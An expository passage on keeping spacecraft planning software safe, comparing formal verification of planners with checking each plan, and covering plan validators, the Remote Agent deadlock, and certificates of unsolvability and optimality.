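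A spacecraft may not need the fastest planner. The Remote Agent's plans were small, and the mission could wait over an hour for one. Memory may be a greater obstacle than speed, since the verified encoder often ran out of memory even with a limit more than a hundred times the Remote Agent's total memory of 32 megabytes.

Researchers have also verified programs that plan under uncertainty with Markov decision processes, models that assign probabilities to the results of each action. The solution is a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, instead of a timed plan. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes several solvers verified in Isabelle/HOL. It also reports tests of a combination in which a fast unverified program does most of the calculation and a verified one performs the last round with exact arithmetic. In *Formally Verified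 Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) extended the approach to problems described by many separate variables and found their verified program practical in experiments.

### The falling cost of proof

The obvious argument against proving planning software correct used to be the amount of work required. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year, too slow for most software that changes regularly.

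AI has made it feasible to verify software on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described how Claude wrote a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days.

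Engineers don't need to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small proof checker will reject any invalid step, so the AI can make mistakes and try again. Checking a plan without trusting the planner relies on the same idea.

Wang and Abdulaziz's project gives more direct evidence about planning. People wrote most of the first part of its proofs and code, which dealt with facts that are either true or false. Claude wrote over 99 percent of the 15,800-line extension to numerical quantities such as battery charge. The extension is about as long as Abdulaziz and Kurz's entire proof, so a soundness proof for a small planning engine is probably practical now.

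The 123 libraries are weaker evidence than they might seem, because their proofs cover much less than the seL4 proof, which showed that the kernel does what its specification requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 test programs built from the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a mathematical model of a processor and operating system. Within those limits, each program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks.

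Memory safety means much the same thing for every program, so Claude could prove it without a full description of what each library was for. Proving a planner sound, however, requires a precise definition of a valid plan. A planner proved memory-safe could still schedule a picture while the main engine is shaking the camera.

Another result from the same project is closer to planner soundness. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, conforms to its published specification. The equivalent for a planner would be a proof that its output always meets a formal definition of a valid plan. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) gives such a definition for part of PDDL, the language planning researchers commonly use to describe problems. A spacecraft planner with its own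 modeling language, like the Remote Agent's, would need a separate definition.

People would still have to write that definition, or at least check it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the Remote Agent team had the same difficulty when they asked spacecraft engineers to review their requirements. A proof of soundness also would not reveal errors in the domain model of the spacecraft.

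Making proofs easier to produce helps least with proving that a planner will always find a plan in time when one exists, because that claim is often false. The Remote Agent's planner, for example, did not always find an existing plan within its time limit. Engineers can get a provable time bound by choosing a simpler search, as they did for the planner on the Perseverance Mars rover, which never backtracks, but such a planner will miss some plans that a more thorough search would find.

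## Why does checking each plan leave less to trust?

A plan checker works through a single plan from beginning to end, tracking the spacecraft's state. Because it doesn't have to search for a plan, it can be a much simpler program than the planner.

### Working through a plan

In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller print a checking algorithm for plans whose activities take time and can overlap. It treats the start and the end of each activity as separate events, because an activity may need one thing in order to begin and change something else when it finishes. It also notes any condition that must hold for the whole activity, such as the constant orientation that the Remote Agent's camera needed during an exposure. The steps are:

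1. Put all the events in order of time, and set the recorded state to the one in which the plan begins.
2. At each event, test whether its conditions hold in the recorded state. If several events happen at the same moment, test that they don't interfere with each other.
3. Update the recorded state with the event's effects.
4. Between each event and the next, test the conditions that must hold throughout the activities then under way.
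5. After the last event, test whether the recorded state meets the goals.

One failed test is enough to reject the plan. Two events interfere if one changes a fact that the other depends on, or if one makes a fact true while the other makes it false. For example, a plan can't switch the camera off at the exact moment a picture begins.

This algorithm handles facts that are either true or false. A spacecraft also has limits on quantities such as battery charge, so its checker must keep a running total of each quantity and compare it with the limit at the events and between them.

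Take a rover whose battery holds 150 watt-hours at 9:00 and must never fall below 60. (These are illustrative figures, which ignore the power an idle rover draws and any power from solar panels.) The plan has four activities:

| Activity | Time | Power | Energy used | Battery at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preheat the motors | 9:00–9:30 | 40 W | 20 Wh | 130 Wh |
| Drive | 9:30–10:30 | 60 W | 60 Wh | 70 Wh |
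| Take pictures | 10:30–10:45 | 20 W | 5 Wh | 65 Wh |
| Transmit | 10:45–11:00 | 40 W | 10 Wh | 55 Wh |

Most of the tests pass. The drive requires warm motors, and the motors are warm once the preheating ends. Taking pictures requires the rover to have stopped at the right place, and sending them requires that they be in storage. The rover has sent its pictures by 11:00, so the plan also achieves its goal.

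At 10:45 the rover's battery has 5 watt-hours to spare, which a 40-watt transmitter uses up in seven and a half minutes. The battery drops below its limit halfway through the transmission, so the checker rejects the plan.

Suppose the planner then produces a plan with a 50-minute drive. The drive uses 50 watt-hours, so the battery levels are 130, 80, 75 and 65. The new plan passes, provided the rover can still reach the right place in 50 minutes. The planner had to find this change, but the checker only had to repeat the arithmetic.

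If the rover transmitted while driving, the checker would add the two power draws together for as long as they overlapped.

### Limits that a plan breaks between events

In the rover example, each activity draws constant power, so the battery level falls in a straight line and is lowest at the end of the activity. Testing the level at those moments is enough. With solar panels, the charge can dip below the limit in the middle of an activity and recover before the end, so those tests can miss it.

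VAL, the plan checker that most international planning competitions have used, can handle such cases. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, give an example of a condition that must hold from time 0 to time 3:

*t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 > 0

The expression equals 1 at the start of the interval and 73 at the end, so it would pass a test at either point. But it equals −1 at *t* = 1, so VAL has to check whether it reaches zero anywhere in the interval.

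This is hard for some expressions, so VAL accepts only certain kinds. Howey and colleagues proved that every quantity follows a polynomial, like the one above, if the rates of change use only simple arithmetic and no quantity's rate of change depends on that quantity, even indirectly. A car's distance meets this condition if it depends on the car's speed, and the speed depends on the acceleration. Batteries can be more complicated, and VAL needed exponential functions and numerical approximations to model the one on the Mars lander Beagle 2.

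The same researchers had been studying how software could help plan Beagle 2's work, and they kept using its planning model after the lander was lost. *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) describes a plan for examining a rock named "peanuts". VAL rejected the first version because the microscope was out of focus and the lander's arm was in the wrong place. Software built around VAL added a focusing activity and an arm movement, but the movement overlapped with a close-up picture that required the arm to stay still. The plan passed after the software scheduled the picture 99 seconds earlier and the movement 66 seconds later.

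The researchers then checked the same plan with the battery near its minimum at the start. VAL rejected it because the instruments would use power faster than the solar panels could supply it early in the day, and the charge would fall below the limit. A plan that is safe on one morning can therefore be unsafe on another, and a checker that received the wrong battery level could have passed this plan.

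### One pass against a search

The checker goes through the plan once. The Remote Agent's larger plans had 25 activities, and so at most 50 events with 49 gaps between them. Even if all 25 activities were under way in every gap and each had a condition to maintain, the checker would test those conditions only 1,225 times. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that, for planning problems built from true-or-false facts, a program can check a given sequence of steps in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square.

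A planner has to choose the activities. If it can choose among ten at each of 25 steps, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences, without counting the different times each activity could start. Good planners avoid examining most of these, but no known method can do so on every problem.

Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that, in general, even deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for planning would therefore solve all of them fast, and computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists.

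Bylander's proof has two parts. The first shows that planning belongs to PSPACE by giving a method that uses little memory. Suppose a program must find out whether one state can be reached from another in at most 1,024 steps. It tries every possible halfway state, checking whether that state can be reached in at most 512 steps and the goal in at most 512 more. It splits each half in the same way until it reaches single steps. It needs to store only about ten halfway states at a time, although trying all the combinations can take an enormous amount of time.

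He shows that planning is as hard as any problem in the class by describing how the actions in a planning problem can imitate the steps of any computer with limited memory. A planner that could quickly solve the resulting problem could also quickly predict what that computer would eventually do. This works even if each action has only two conditions and two effects. The exact difficulty with one condition and one effect is still unknown, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

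Checking a plan can take a long time, because a plan can be extremely long compared with the problem it solves. For example, a planner might have to turn on every switch in a row that starts with all of them off. It may turn a switch on only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off again. Three switches take seven steps, but 20 take 1,048,575, because the switches must pass through every combination of on and off. A checker goes through the plan only once, but it still has to check every step. Abdulaziz and Kurz note that, under a standard assumption, no other kind of evidence could always be short either, so checking can take as long as finding the answer.

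I don't expect any of this to be a problem for a spacecraft whose plans have 25 activities. An engineer can also set a maximum length and have the checker reject longer plans. Checking a plan within that limit will be quick, though finding one may still be hard.

The contrast between planning and checking is sharper when plans involve quantities. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, report that planning with numerical variables is undecidable in most variations. Checking a plan still takes only ordinary arithmetic, as in the rover example, if the quantities change in simple steps or at a constant rate.

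Wang and Abdulaziz describe a plan as its own certificate, because a checker can confirm it by carrying out the steps. The planner therefore doesn't have to produce extra evidence. However, showing that no plan exists usually requires a separate, much longer certificate.

### What drops out of the trusted base

The case for leaving the planner untrusted rests on four premises:

1. The executive runs a plan only if the checker has accepted it.
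2. The checker accepts a plan only if it meets the checker's constraints.
3. Any plan that meets those constraints is safe if the spacecraft starts in the recorded state and carries out the plan as written.
4. The recorded state is accurate, and the executive and the hardware carry out the plan as written.

Every plan the spacecraft runs is therefore safe. None of the premises is about the planner, so this would hold even if the planner chose activities at random, although few of its plans would then pass the check.

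If engineers verify the planner instead, the argument depends on every plan the planner returns obeying the domain model. The table compares what must be correct under each strategy for the spacecraft's plans to be safe.

| What has to be correct | When engineers verify the planner | When a checker tests each plan |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's search program | Yes | No |
| The rules of thumb that guide the search | Only if the evidence comes from tests | No |
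| Later changes to the planner | Yes, so they need new tests or a new proof | No |
| The plan checker | No | Yes |
| The description of what is safe | Yes, in the domain model | Yes, in the checker's constraints |
| The record of the spacecraft's current state | Yes | Yes |
| The executive | Yes | Yes |
| The operating system and hardware | Yes | Yes |

The row on later changes may matter most in practice. Before the flight, the Remote Agent team rejected some repairs because they might introduce new faults. With a trusted checker on board, a faulty repair to the planner could still have left the probe without a plan, but it could not have made the probe run a plan that broke the checker's constraints. Engineers could also replace a planner during a mission without having to show again that its plans are safe.

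Not having to trust the planner also helps when its search is hard to analyze. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) describes MrSPOCK, a ground-based planner that drafts three-month plans for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter. MrSPOCK combines a general planning program with a special-purpose solver and a genetic algorithm, which improves plans by repeatedly varying them and keeping the better ones. The special-purpose solver had to enforce some rules that were missing from the domain model, such as leaving two to five orbits between maintenance periods. A soundness proof would have to cover all these parts and how they work together.

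Checking a finished plan avoids having to prove the planner correct, and Cesta and colleagues describe it as "much easier". They translated the planner's model and its plans into the input languages of two existing model checkers. They then added a small automaton, called an observer, that enters a failure state if, for instance, the plan schedules science away from the orbiter's closest approach to Mars.

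However, their method still leaves a good deal to trust, because the translator and the model checker must both be correct, and general-purpose model checkers are complicated programs. Abdulaziz and Koller raise the same objection to another group's method, which translates plans into temporal logic. Checking each plan does little to reduce what must be trusted if the checker is as complicated as the planner.

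If the planner and checker share a computer, the premise that the executive runs only accepted plans also depends on the operating system, which is why the table includes it. The operating system has to stop a faulty planner from overwriting the checker's memory, changing a plan after the checker has accepted it, or taking up so much processor time that the executive can't respond to a fault.

A more serious objection is that a checker removes the need to trust the search program, but most errors may be elsewhere. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005), in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, write that most errors in planning systems are in the domain models. A checker still needs a correct description of what is safe. The Remote Agent's search program was stable well before the flight, so a checker might have found few errors in it.

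I think the objection is right about where the errors are, but it doesn't account for how much shorter the checker's description can be. A planner's description has to cover everything about how to get things done, including which activities produce which results. If a checker checks only safety, its description can leave out most of that, along with the goals. The Remote Agent team, for example, wrote only a small set of separate requirements for its test oracle.

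### Bugs in the checkers

VAL has been used unusually heavily. It was built for a planning competition in 2002, where it checked several thousand plans, and competitors used it to debug their planners. Checkers of this kind are still standard tools. *SCOPE* (2026) uses one to find logical errors in plans before trying them in a simulator. Its planning system then revises the plan using the checker's report of which step failed and why.

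Howey and colleagues argue that a common checker is useful even for planners already proved sound, because each proof depends on its authors' own definition of a valid plan. Two planners could both have correct proofs even if one allows two activities to end at the same moment and the other doesn't.

VAL still had bugs after years of use. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, compared it with their own new checker and with INVAL, an existing checker whose author tried to keep the code close to the definition of the planning language. VAL crashed on 111 competition problems. It also sometimes rejected a valid plan if one of the actions had no conditions. INVAL could run forever if the types in a problem referred to each other in a circle.

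They also found a bug that makes VAL accept an invalid plan. In their example, an action needs a fact to be true of the objects OA and OB, but VAL allows the action if the fact is true of O and AOB instead. Both pairs spell OAOB when joined, so VAL was presumably comparing the joined names. The competition problems had never exposed this bug.

A checker could crash, reject a good plan, or accept a bad one. Only accepting a bad plan would undermine the safety argument, which depends on accepted plans being good. The other two failures would only delay the spacecraft, as long as the executive treats a missing verdict as a rejection.

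Abdulaziz and Lammich's checker was, as far as they knew, the first with a formal proof of correctness. They first defined a valid plan mathematically in Isabelle/HOL. The definition took 50 lines, compared with 163 lines of code for the same purpose in INVAL and 224 in VAL, although they caution that such counts are only a rough guide. They then wrote an efficient checker and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition, so anyone can learn what the checker does from the definition without reading the optimized code.

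The definition could still be wrong, so they proved several things that ought to follow from a correct one. For instance, carrying out a well-formed plan can't produce a meaningless state, such as one that refers to an undeclared object. They also proved that their definition agrees with an older account of what actions do. Users still have to trust some unverified parts, including the program that reads the problem and the plan from a file.

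Verification did not slow the checking much. On one set of problems, the slowest check took the verified program about two and a half times as long as VAL, while INVAL took nearly a hundred times as long. Verification usually slows a planner more, as Abdulaziz and Kurz found with their encoder.

Abdulaziz and Koller extended this work to activities with durations. Their verified checker agreed with VAL on every plan they tried. It was slower, but never took more than a second.

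Abdulaziz and Koller's checker also differs from VAL in how it handles events that are very close together. VAL requires a minimum gap, set by the user, between events that would interfere if they coincided. If the gap is too large, VAL will reject some valid plans. Abdulaziz and Koller's checker uses exact fractions and accepts any gap greater than zero. This makes their definition simpler, but a spacecraft would probably still need the minimum gap, because an executive can't reliably switch the camera on a billionth of a second before the picture starts, even if the checker accepts a plan that requires it.

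A larger limitation is that their checker does not support numerical quantities, so it could not check the battery in the rover example. VAL can, but it has not been proved correct. Engineers who wanted a verified checker for a spacecraft would have to add support for numerical quantities to both the program and its proof. That now looks manageable, since Claude wrote nearly all of a similar extension for Wang and Abdulaziz.

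### The same argument in other fields

Programmers have used this argument for decades. Abdulaziz and Kurz credit Mehlhorn and Näher with pioneering certified computation, in which a program supplies a certificate with each answer. Mehlhorn and Näher applied it to LEDA, a software library, in the 1990s.

Suppose a program reports that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, and supplies the numbers 3 and −2 as a certificate. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so it can't be larger than 6. The user can be sure of the answer without knowing anything about the program that found it.

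Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s, applies the idea to programs from untrusted sources. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, such as never writing outside its own area of memory. The receiving computer works out from the program's code what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof. If somebody alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered code, in which case that code also obeys the policy. The receiver doesn't have to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler.

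The code synthesis that Brat and Jonsson recommended follows the same pattern, with a theorem prover certifying the generated code. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used this method to avoid verifying the generator, a large job that engineers would have to repeat after every change. A wrong annotation might make the proof fail, but it could not make unsafe code pass, because the prover also had to prove the annotations.

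The program that a generator writes can itself be a planner. In the workshop that Fox and colleagues organized, Becker and Smith describe Planware, which can write a scheduler of about 100,000 lines in a few minutes from a model of the tasks and resources. They propose that Planware also write a proof that the scheduler is consistent with the model, because proofs are much easier to check than to generate. Engineers could then verify the scheduler by checking the proof, without having to trust Planware. Planware did not yet provide any such guarantee when they wrote.

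Civil aviation rules apply this argument. Under DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities use to assess aircraft software, a company has to qualify a tool (provide evidence that it is reliable) only if the tool replaces or automates a step the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. If engineers review and test automatically generated code as they would handwritten code, they don't have to qualify the generator.

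DO-178C also generally requires less evidence about a tool that only checks software than about one that writes it, because a faulty checking tool can miss an error but can't put one into the aircraft, as a faulty code generator can.

These rules are for tools that engineers use on the ground, where they have time to investigate a surprising result. A plan checker on a spacecraft would be flight software, and the executive would act on its result within moments. Engineers would therefore have to verify the checker as thoroughly as they verify the executive.

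## What can go wrong when every plan passes its check?

A spacecraft can fail even if it runs only plans that have passed a check. The checker may rely on wrong facts about the spacecraft, the executive may fail while carrying out a good plan, or conditions may change after the check. A plan that passes may also waste time or fuel. Rejecting a plan is also risky, because the spacecraft may then have nothing to run when it needs to act.

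### A mistake the planner and checker share

In the battery example, the checker approved a plan with a 50-minute drive because it predicted that the rover's battery would finish at 65 watt-hours, above the minimum of 60. The prediction assumed that driving draws 60 watts. If the motors really draw 75 watts, perhaps because the sand is softer than expected, the drive uses 62.5 watt-hours instead of 50, and the battery finishes at 52.5. The checker did the arithmetic correctly but used the same wrong figure for driving power as the planner.

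A simple formula shows how much this matters:

P(unsafe) = P(bad plan) × P(passes, given bad)

A bad plan here is one that would break a limit on the real spacecraft, whatever the model predicts. Suppose one plan in 100 is bad and the checker misses one in every 1,000 bad plans. Then the spacecraft runs a bad plan once for every 100,000 plans proposed.

Now suppose that a tenth of the bad plans come from an error that the checker shares. It passes all of those, and it still misses one in 1,000 of the others:

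P(passes, given bad) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009

The risk rises a hundredfold, to about one in 1,000. Improving the checker's code would hardly help, because the risk would still be one in 1,000 even if the checker caught every other bad plan.

These figures are invented, but the shared fraction could easily exceed a tenth. If errors in the domain model cause more than half of the bad plans, a checker that uses the same model will stop fewer than half of them.

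The best remedy is to write the checker's constraints independently of the planner's, as the Remote Agent team did with its separate requirements. The numbers also need separate sources, because two engineers who copy the motor's power from the same data sheet will both copy any error in it. One figure might come from the manufacturer and the other from a test drive.

A mathematical proof that the checker works doesn't solve this problem. *RPX* (2026) describes a system for certifying optimization problems that AI agents have rewritten. Its certificates establish how two mathematical models relate, but engineers must still validate separately that the models match the original description in words.

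### A good plan and a stuck executive

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains the fault that interrupted the Remote Agent in flight. The fault was in the executive, so no check of the plan could have caught it.

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of Monday, May 17, 1999. It ran well for most of a day and achieved 70 percent of the experiment's objectives. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the first sign of trouble came at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, when the Remote Agent did not shut down the ion engine as expected. The executive had stopped issuing commands, although the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy.

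The cause was a deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for something that only the other can provide. One of the tasks ran in a loop. It waited for an event, then signaled a second task, which produced the next event. An event might arrive while the first task was busy, so the task also kept a count of the events it had dealt with. Each time round the loop, it did the following:

1. It compared its own count with the current count of events.
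2. If the two matched, it went to sleep until the next event.
3. It updated its count and signaled the second task.

On this occasion, an event arrived after the first task had made its comparison and found nothing new, but before it had gone to sleep, so the task went to sleep without responding to it. The second task would not produce another event until it received a signal from the first, and the first would not send one until an event woke it.

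The usual way to prevent this is a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt. The comparison and the decision to sleep should have been inside one. The gap between them was so short that more than 300 hours of testing on the flight system testbed never triggered the fault.

Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of error two years earlier, in another part of the executive. That part let each task reserve the conditions it depended on, such as the camera being on. A monitoring program watched for reserved conditions that no longer held and interrupted the tasks that needed them. The program checked for new events and then went to sleep, but an event could arrive unnoticed between the two steps.

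The group found the error with SPIN, a model checker that explores every order in which a set of tasks can run. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and about a week verifying it. A typical search took no more than 20 seconds. They found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The group recommended a critical section for the monitoring program.

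The same mistake still made it into flight because, after the study had ended, the developers wrote the code that failed. The group had also set out to evaluate model checking and didn't have the resources to verify the whole executive.

The Remote Agent team found the cause of the deadlock by late Tuesday afternoon. They wrote a fix, but the Deep Space 1 mission decided not to send it because it had received too little testing and the fault was very unlikely to recur. On Friday morning, the team ran a new six-hour scenario with the faulty code still on board and completed the remaining 30 percent of the objectives.

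Havelund's group then tried to find the fault over a weekend. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they recognized the pattern from 1997. Others turned the relevant part into a small model, and by Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock.

Verifying the planner would not have prevented this either. But engineers who don't have to verify the planner can spend more effort on the executive, where model checking has already been useful. They would have to repeat the model checking whenever the code changed. The 1997 model also left out many details, and the group had no proof that it preserved every error in the original code.

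### Hours between the check and the activity

A checker predicts a plan's outcome from the spacecraft state it receives, and that prediction can go out of date. The Remote Agent's plans could begin hours after the executive requested them and run for many more hours. In that time a battery can get colder or an instrument can fail.

Checking is harder when a plan leaves the executive some choice of timing, because one plan then stands for many possible sequences of events. Suppose the rover's plan allows the drive to take 40 to 60 minutes. If driving uses 60 watts, the battery finishes at 75 watt-hours after the shortest drive and 55 after the longest. A checker that tested only a 50-minute drive would approve a plan that could break the battery limit.

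Testing every version is hopeless for larger plans, because the number of versions grows exponentially with the number of activities.

The checker can often test all the versions of a plan together. For timing rules, it can calculate the shortest and longest gaps that the plan allows between every pair of events, then compare those gaps with the rules. A standard method takes roughly *n*³ steps for *n* events, or about 125,000 steps for a plan with 50 events. For the battery, the checker can assume that every activity lasts as long and draws as much power as the plan permits. This rejects some plans that would have turned out fine, but it doesn't approve a plan just because one version is safe.

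Engineers can also add a margin. If the checker required 70 watt-hours at the end instead of 60, the planner would have to choose a closer target, perhaps one that takes 40 minutes to reach and leaves a predicted charge of 75 watt-hours. If the motors actually drew 75 watts, the battery would still finish at 65 watt-hours. On days when the original figure was right, the margin would needlessly shorten the drive by ten minutes.

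Checking a plan is quick, so the executive can also run the checker again before each activity, using fresh readings. This can catch some shared errors. In the plan with the 50-minute drive, the rover should have 80 watt-hours left when it stops at 10:20, but with the stronger current it has 67.5. The remaining activities need 15, so the checker now predicts a final charge of 52.5, which is below the battery's limit. The checker's figure for driving is still wrong, but this prediction doesn't use it because the drive is over. The checker rejects the rest of the plan while the battery is still above its limit, and the rover can take its pictures and send them another day.

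A monitor can react even sooner by comparing readings with predictions during the activity. The extra 15 watts put the battery 2 watt-hours below the predicted level after eight minutes, so a monitor with a threshold under 2 watt-hours would stop the drive by 9:38.

Rechecking and monitoring can't undo what the spacecraft has already done. A reading after an engine burn may show that too much fuel was used, but the fuel is already gone. The monitor and its sensors also become part of the trusted base, and the monitor can have bugs, as did the monitoring program that Havelund's group studied in 1997.

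### When there is no approved plan

Rejecting a plan during a quiet cruise between planets usually causes only a delay, but for a maneuver with a deadline, the spacecraft needs a fallback plan already stored on board.

Mars Pathfinder, which landed in 1997, had a stored plan in case its radio receiver failed at landing. *Priority Inversion* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1999) reports that the spacecraft would then have carried out a 60-day mission on its own, including deploying the rover. People can examine a stored plan at leisure before launch, but they cannot know exactly what state the spacecraft will be in when it needs the plan.

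The checker can help keep the fallback usable by making its needs a constraint on every plan. For example, if the fallback is a stored plan for entering orbit that needs a certain amount of battery charge, the checker should reject any earlier plan that would leave less than that amount above the battery's lower limit.

Requesting another plan after each rejection can also let a bad plan through. If the request is impossible, every plan the planner produces is bad. Suppose the checker misses one bad plan in 1,000, and its misses are independent. After 1,000 attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one bad plan has passed. The executive should therefore limit the number of attempts, then drop a goal or use the fallback.

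### Proving that no plan exists

Before the spacecraft drops a goal, it would help to know whether the request is impossible or the planner ran out of time. The planner's own report isn't enough to tell, because a bug may have made the planner overlook a plan. To discourage guessing, the organizers of the first planning competition for unsolvable problems disqualified a planner from a whole group of problems if it wrongly reported one of them as unsolvable.

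Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed that the planner back up its report with a certificate. The certificate describes a set of states, *S*, that meets three conditions:

1. The initial state is in *S*.
2. No goal state is in *S*.
3. Any action that the spacecraft can take in a state in *S* leads to another state in *S*.

The spacecraft starts inside a set of states that it can never leave and that contains no goal, so it can never reach a goal. The planner has to find such a set, and the checker only has to confirm these three conditions.

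The rover shows how this works, although Eriksson and colleagues dealt only with facts that are true or false. Suppose that the drive has to take 60 minutes and that the motors draw 60 watts as planned. The four activities then need 95 watt-hours, but the battery starts at 150 and must stay above 60, so only 90 are available. Let *b* be the battery's charge and *r* the energy that the unfinished activities still need. The set contains every state in which

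*b* − 60 < *r*

The initial state is in the set because 90 is less than 95. No goal state is in the set, because *r* is 0 when nothing remains to be done, and the charge would then have to be below 60, which is under the limit. No action takes the rover out of the set, because a required activity lowers both sides of the inequality by the same amount, any other activity lowers only the left side, and the rover cannot recharge. This proves that the rover cannot reach a goal state, without trying any order of activities.

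A suitable set of states exists for every unsolvable problem, since the planner can always use all the states that the spacecraft can reach. The difficulty is describing this set briefly. Eriksson and colleagues used logical formulas and decision diagrams (compact charts of yes-or-no tests) for which the checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the certificate. But Wang and Abdulaziz point out that, under a standard assumption, the certificate can be exponentially long compared with the problem.

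In the 2017 experiments, the planner proved fewer problems unsolvable when it had to write certificates. Eriksson and colleagues gave it half an hour for each of 702 unsolvable problems. With one method of estimating the distance to the goal, it proved 212 of them unsolvable without certificates and 136 with them, and the checker confirmed 123 of those. With another method, the figures were 223, 191 and 155. The checker ran out of time or memory on the remaining certificates, even though it had up to four hours for each.

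Problems with durations and battery levels are harder. Wang and Abdulaziz's certifying system, allowed 48 gigabytes of memory, failed on all the pallet-carrying problems. It proved 68 of 240 problems unsolvable in a second group, where the robots had less charge for the distances involved. A planner called OPTIC did better on that group, largely by using a simple calculation to show that no robot had enough charge to move at all.

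A spacecraft could run a calculation like that and verify a short certificate such as the one for the rover. General certificates look more useful on Earth, where operators could learn that no plan can achieve all their goals before they send them. Even there, a certificate is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the model's figure for driving power is too high, the checker may confirm that a possible trip is impossible.

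### Safe plans that waste time or fuel

A plan can pass every safety test and still be poor. It might turn the spacecraft back and forth for no reason, or use most of the fuel on a minor goal. If the planner is untrusted, we have no basis for expecting better plans.

The simplest remedy is to have the checker enforce a minimum plan quality. It can reject a plan that uses more than a set amount of fuel or achieves too few goals, and the extra arithmetic is trivial. Any plan that passes is then good enough, though a much better one may exist.

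To show that no better plan exists, the planner has to provide an optimality certificate. If a plan uses 30 units, one approach is to set a limit of 29 and show that the problem then has no solution. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) gives an example where this works badly, in which the task is to turn on a row of lights, each with its own switch. With 30 lights, a good planner finds the best plan after examining 30 states, but it would need to examine about a billion to show that 29 units are too few. The program that adds the limit to the problem is also unverified, so bugs in it could go unnoticed.

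In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) avoid this by adding the cost so far to the kind of certificate that Eriksson and colleagues devised. For the lights, the certificate could state that the cost so far is always at least the number of lights that are on. This is true at the start, when both are zero. Turning on a light adds one to both, and turning one off raises the cost and lowers the number that are on. So when all 30 are on, the cost is at least 30.

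A certificate of this kind is useful even when the plan isn't the best possible. If a plan uses 90 units of fuel and a certificate shows that every plan needs at least 85, engineers know that another plan could save at most 5 units.

Dold and colleagues argue that A*, a widely used search method, can produce these certificates with only a constant-factor increase in running time. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an entry in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, contains a machine-checked proof that the certificates are sound. AI models wrote the entry's proofs, and Claude Fable 5 completed the later parts with little human help.

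Mugdan and colleagues found that an earlier method, which also tracks lower bounds on cost, made planning take about ten times as long on average. Depending on the search method, the planner produced certificates for 82 or 88 percent of the problems it could otherwise solve, and the checker confirmed 86 or 98 percent of those certificates.

Checking can even take longer than solving. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that, for a related kind of optimization, the median checking time was nearly six times the solving time. The check was still worthwhile because it exposed results that established solvers had wrongly reported as optimal, including nine from the commercial solver Gurobi.

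Engineers can prove a property of the planner instead of producing a separate certificate for every plan. A* returns an optimal plan if its estimates of the remaining cost are never too high. In *LeanPlan* (2026), a language model writes the program that makes these estimates, along with a machine-checked proof that they never exceed the true cost. The rest of the search program must also be correct, so engineers must again do some of the planner verification that plan checking was meant to avoid.

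For most spacecraft, a threshold in the checker is probably better than a certificate of optimality. The certificates that Mugdan, Dold and their colleagues describe apply to classical planning, where activities have fixed costs and no durations. A rover's team would also usually care more about achieving the day's main goals with charge to spare than about using the least possible energy.

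## How have planners in flight been kept safe?

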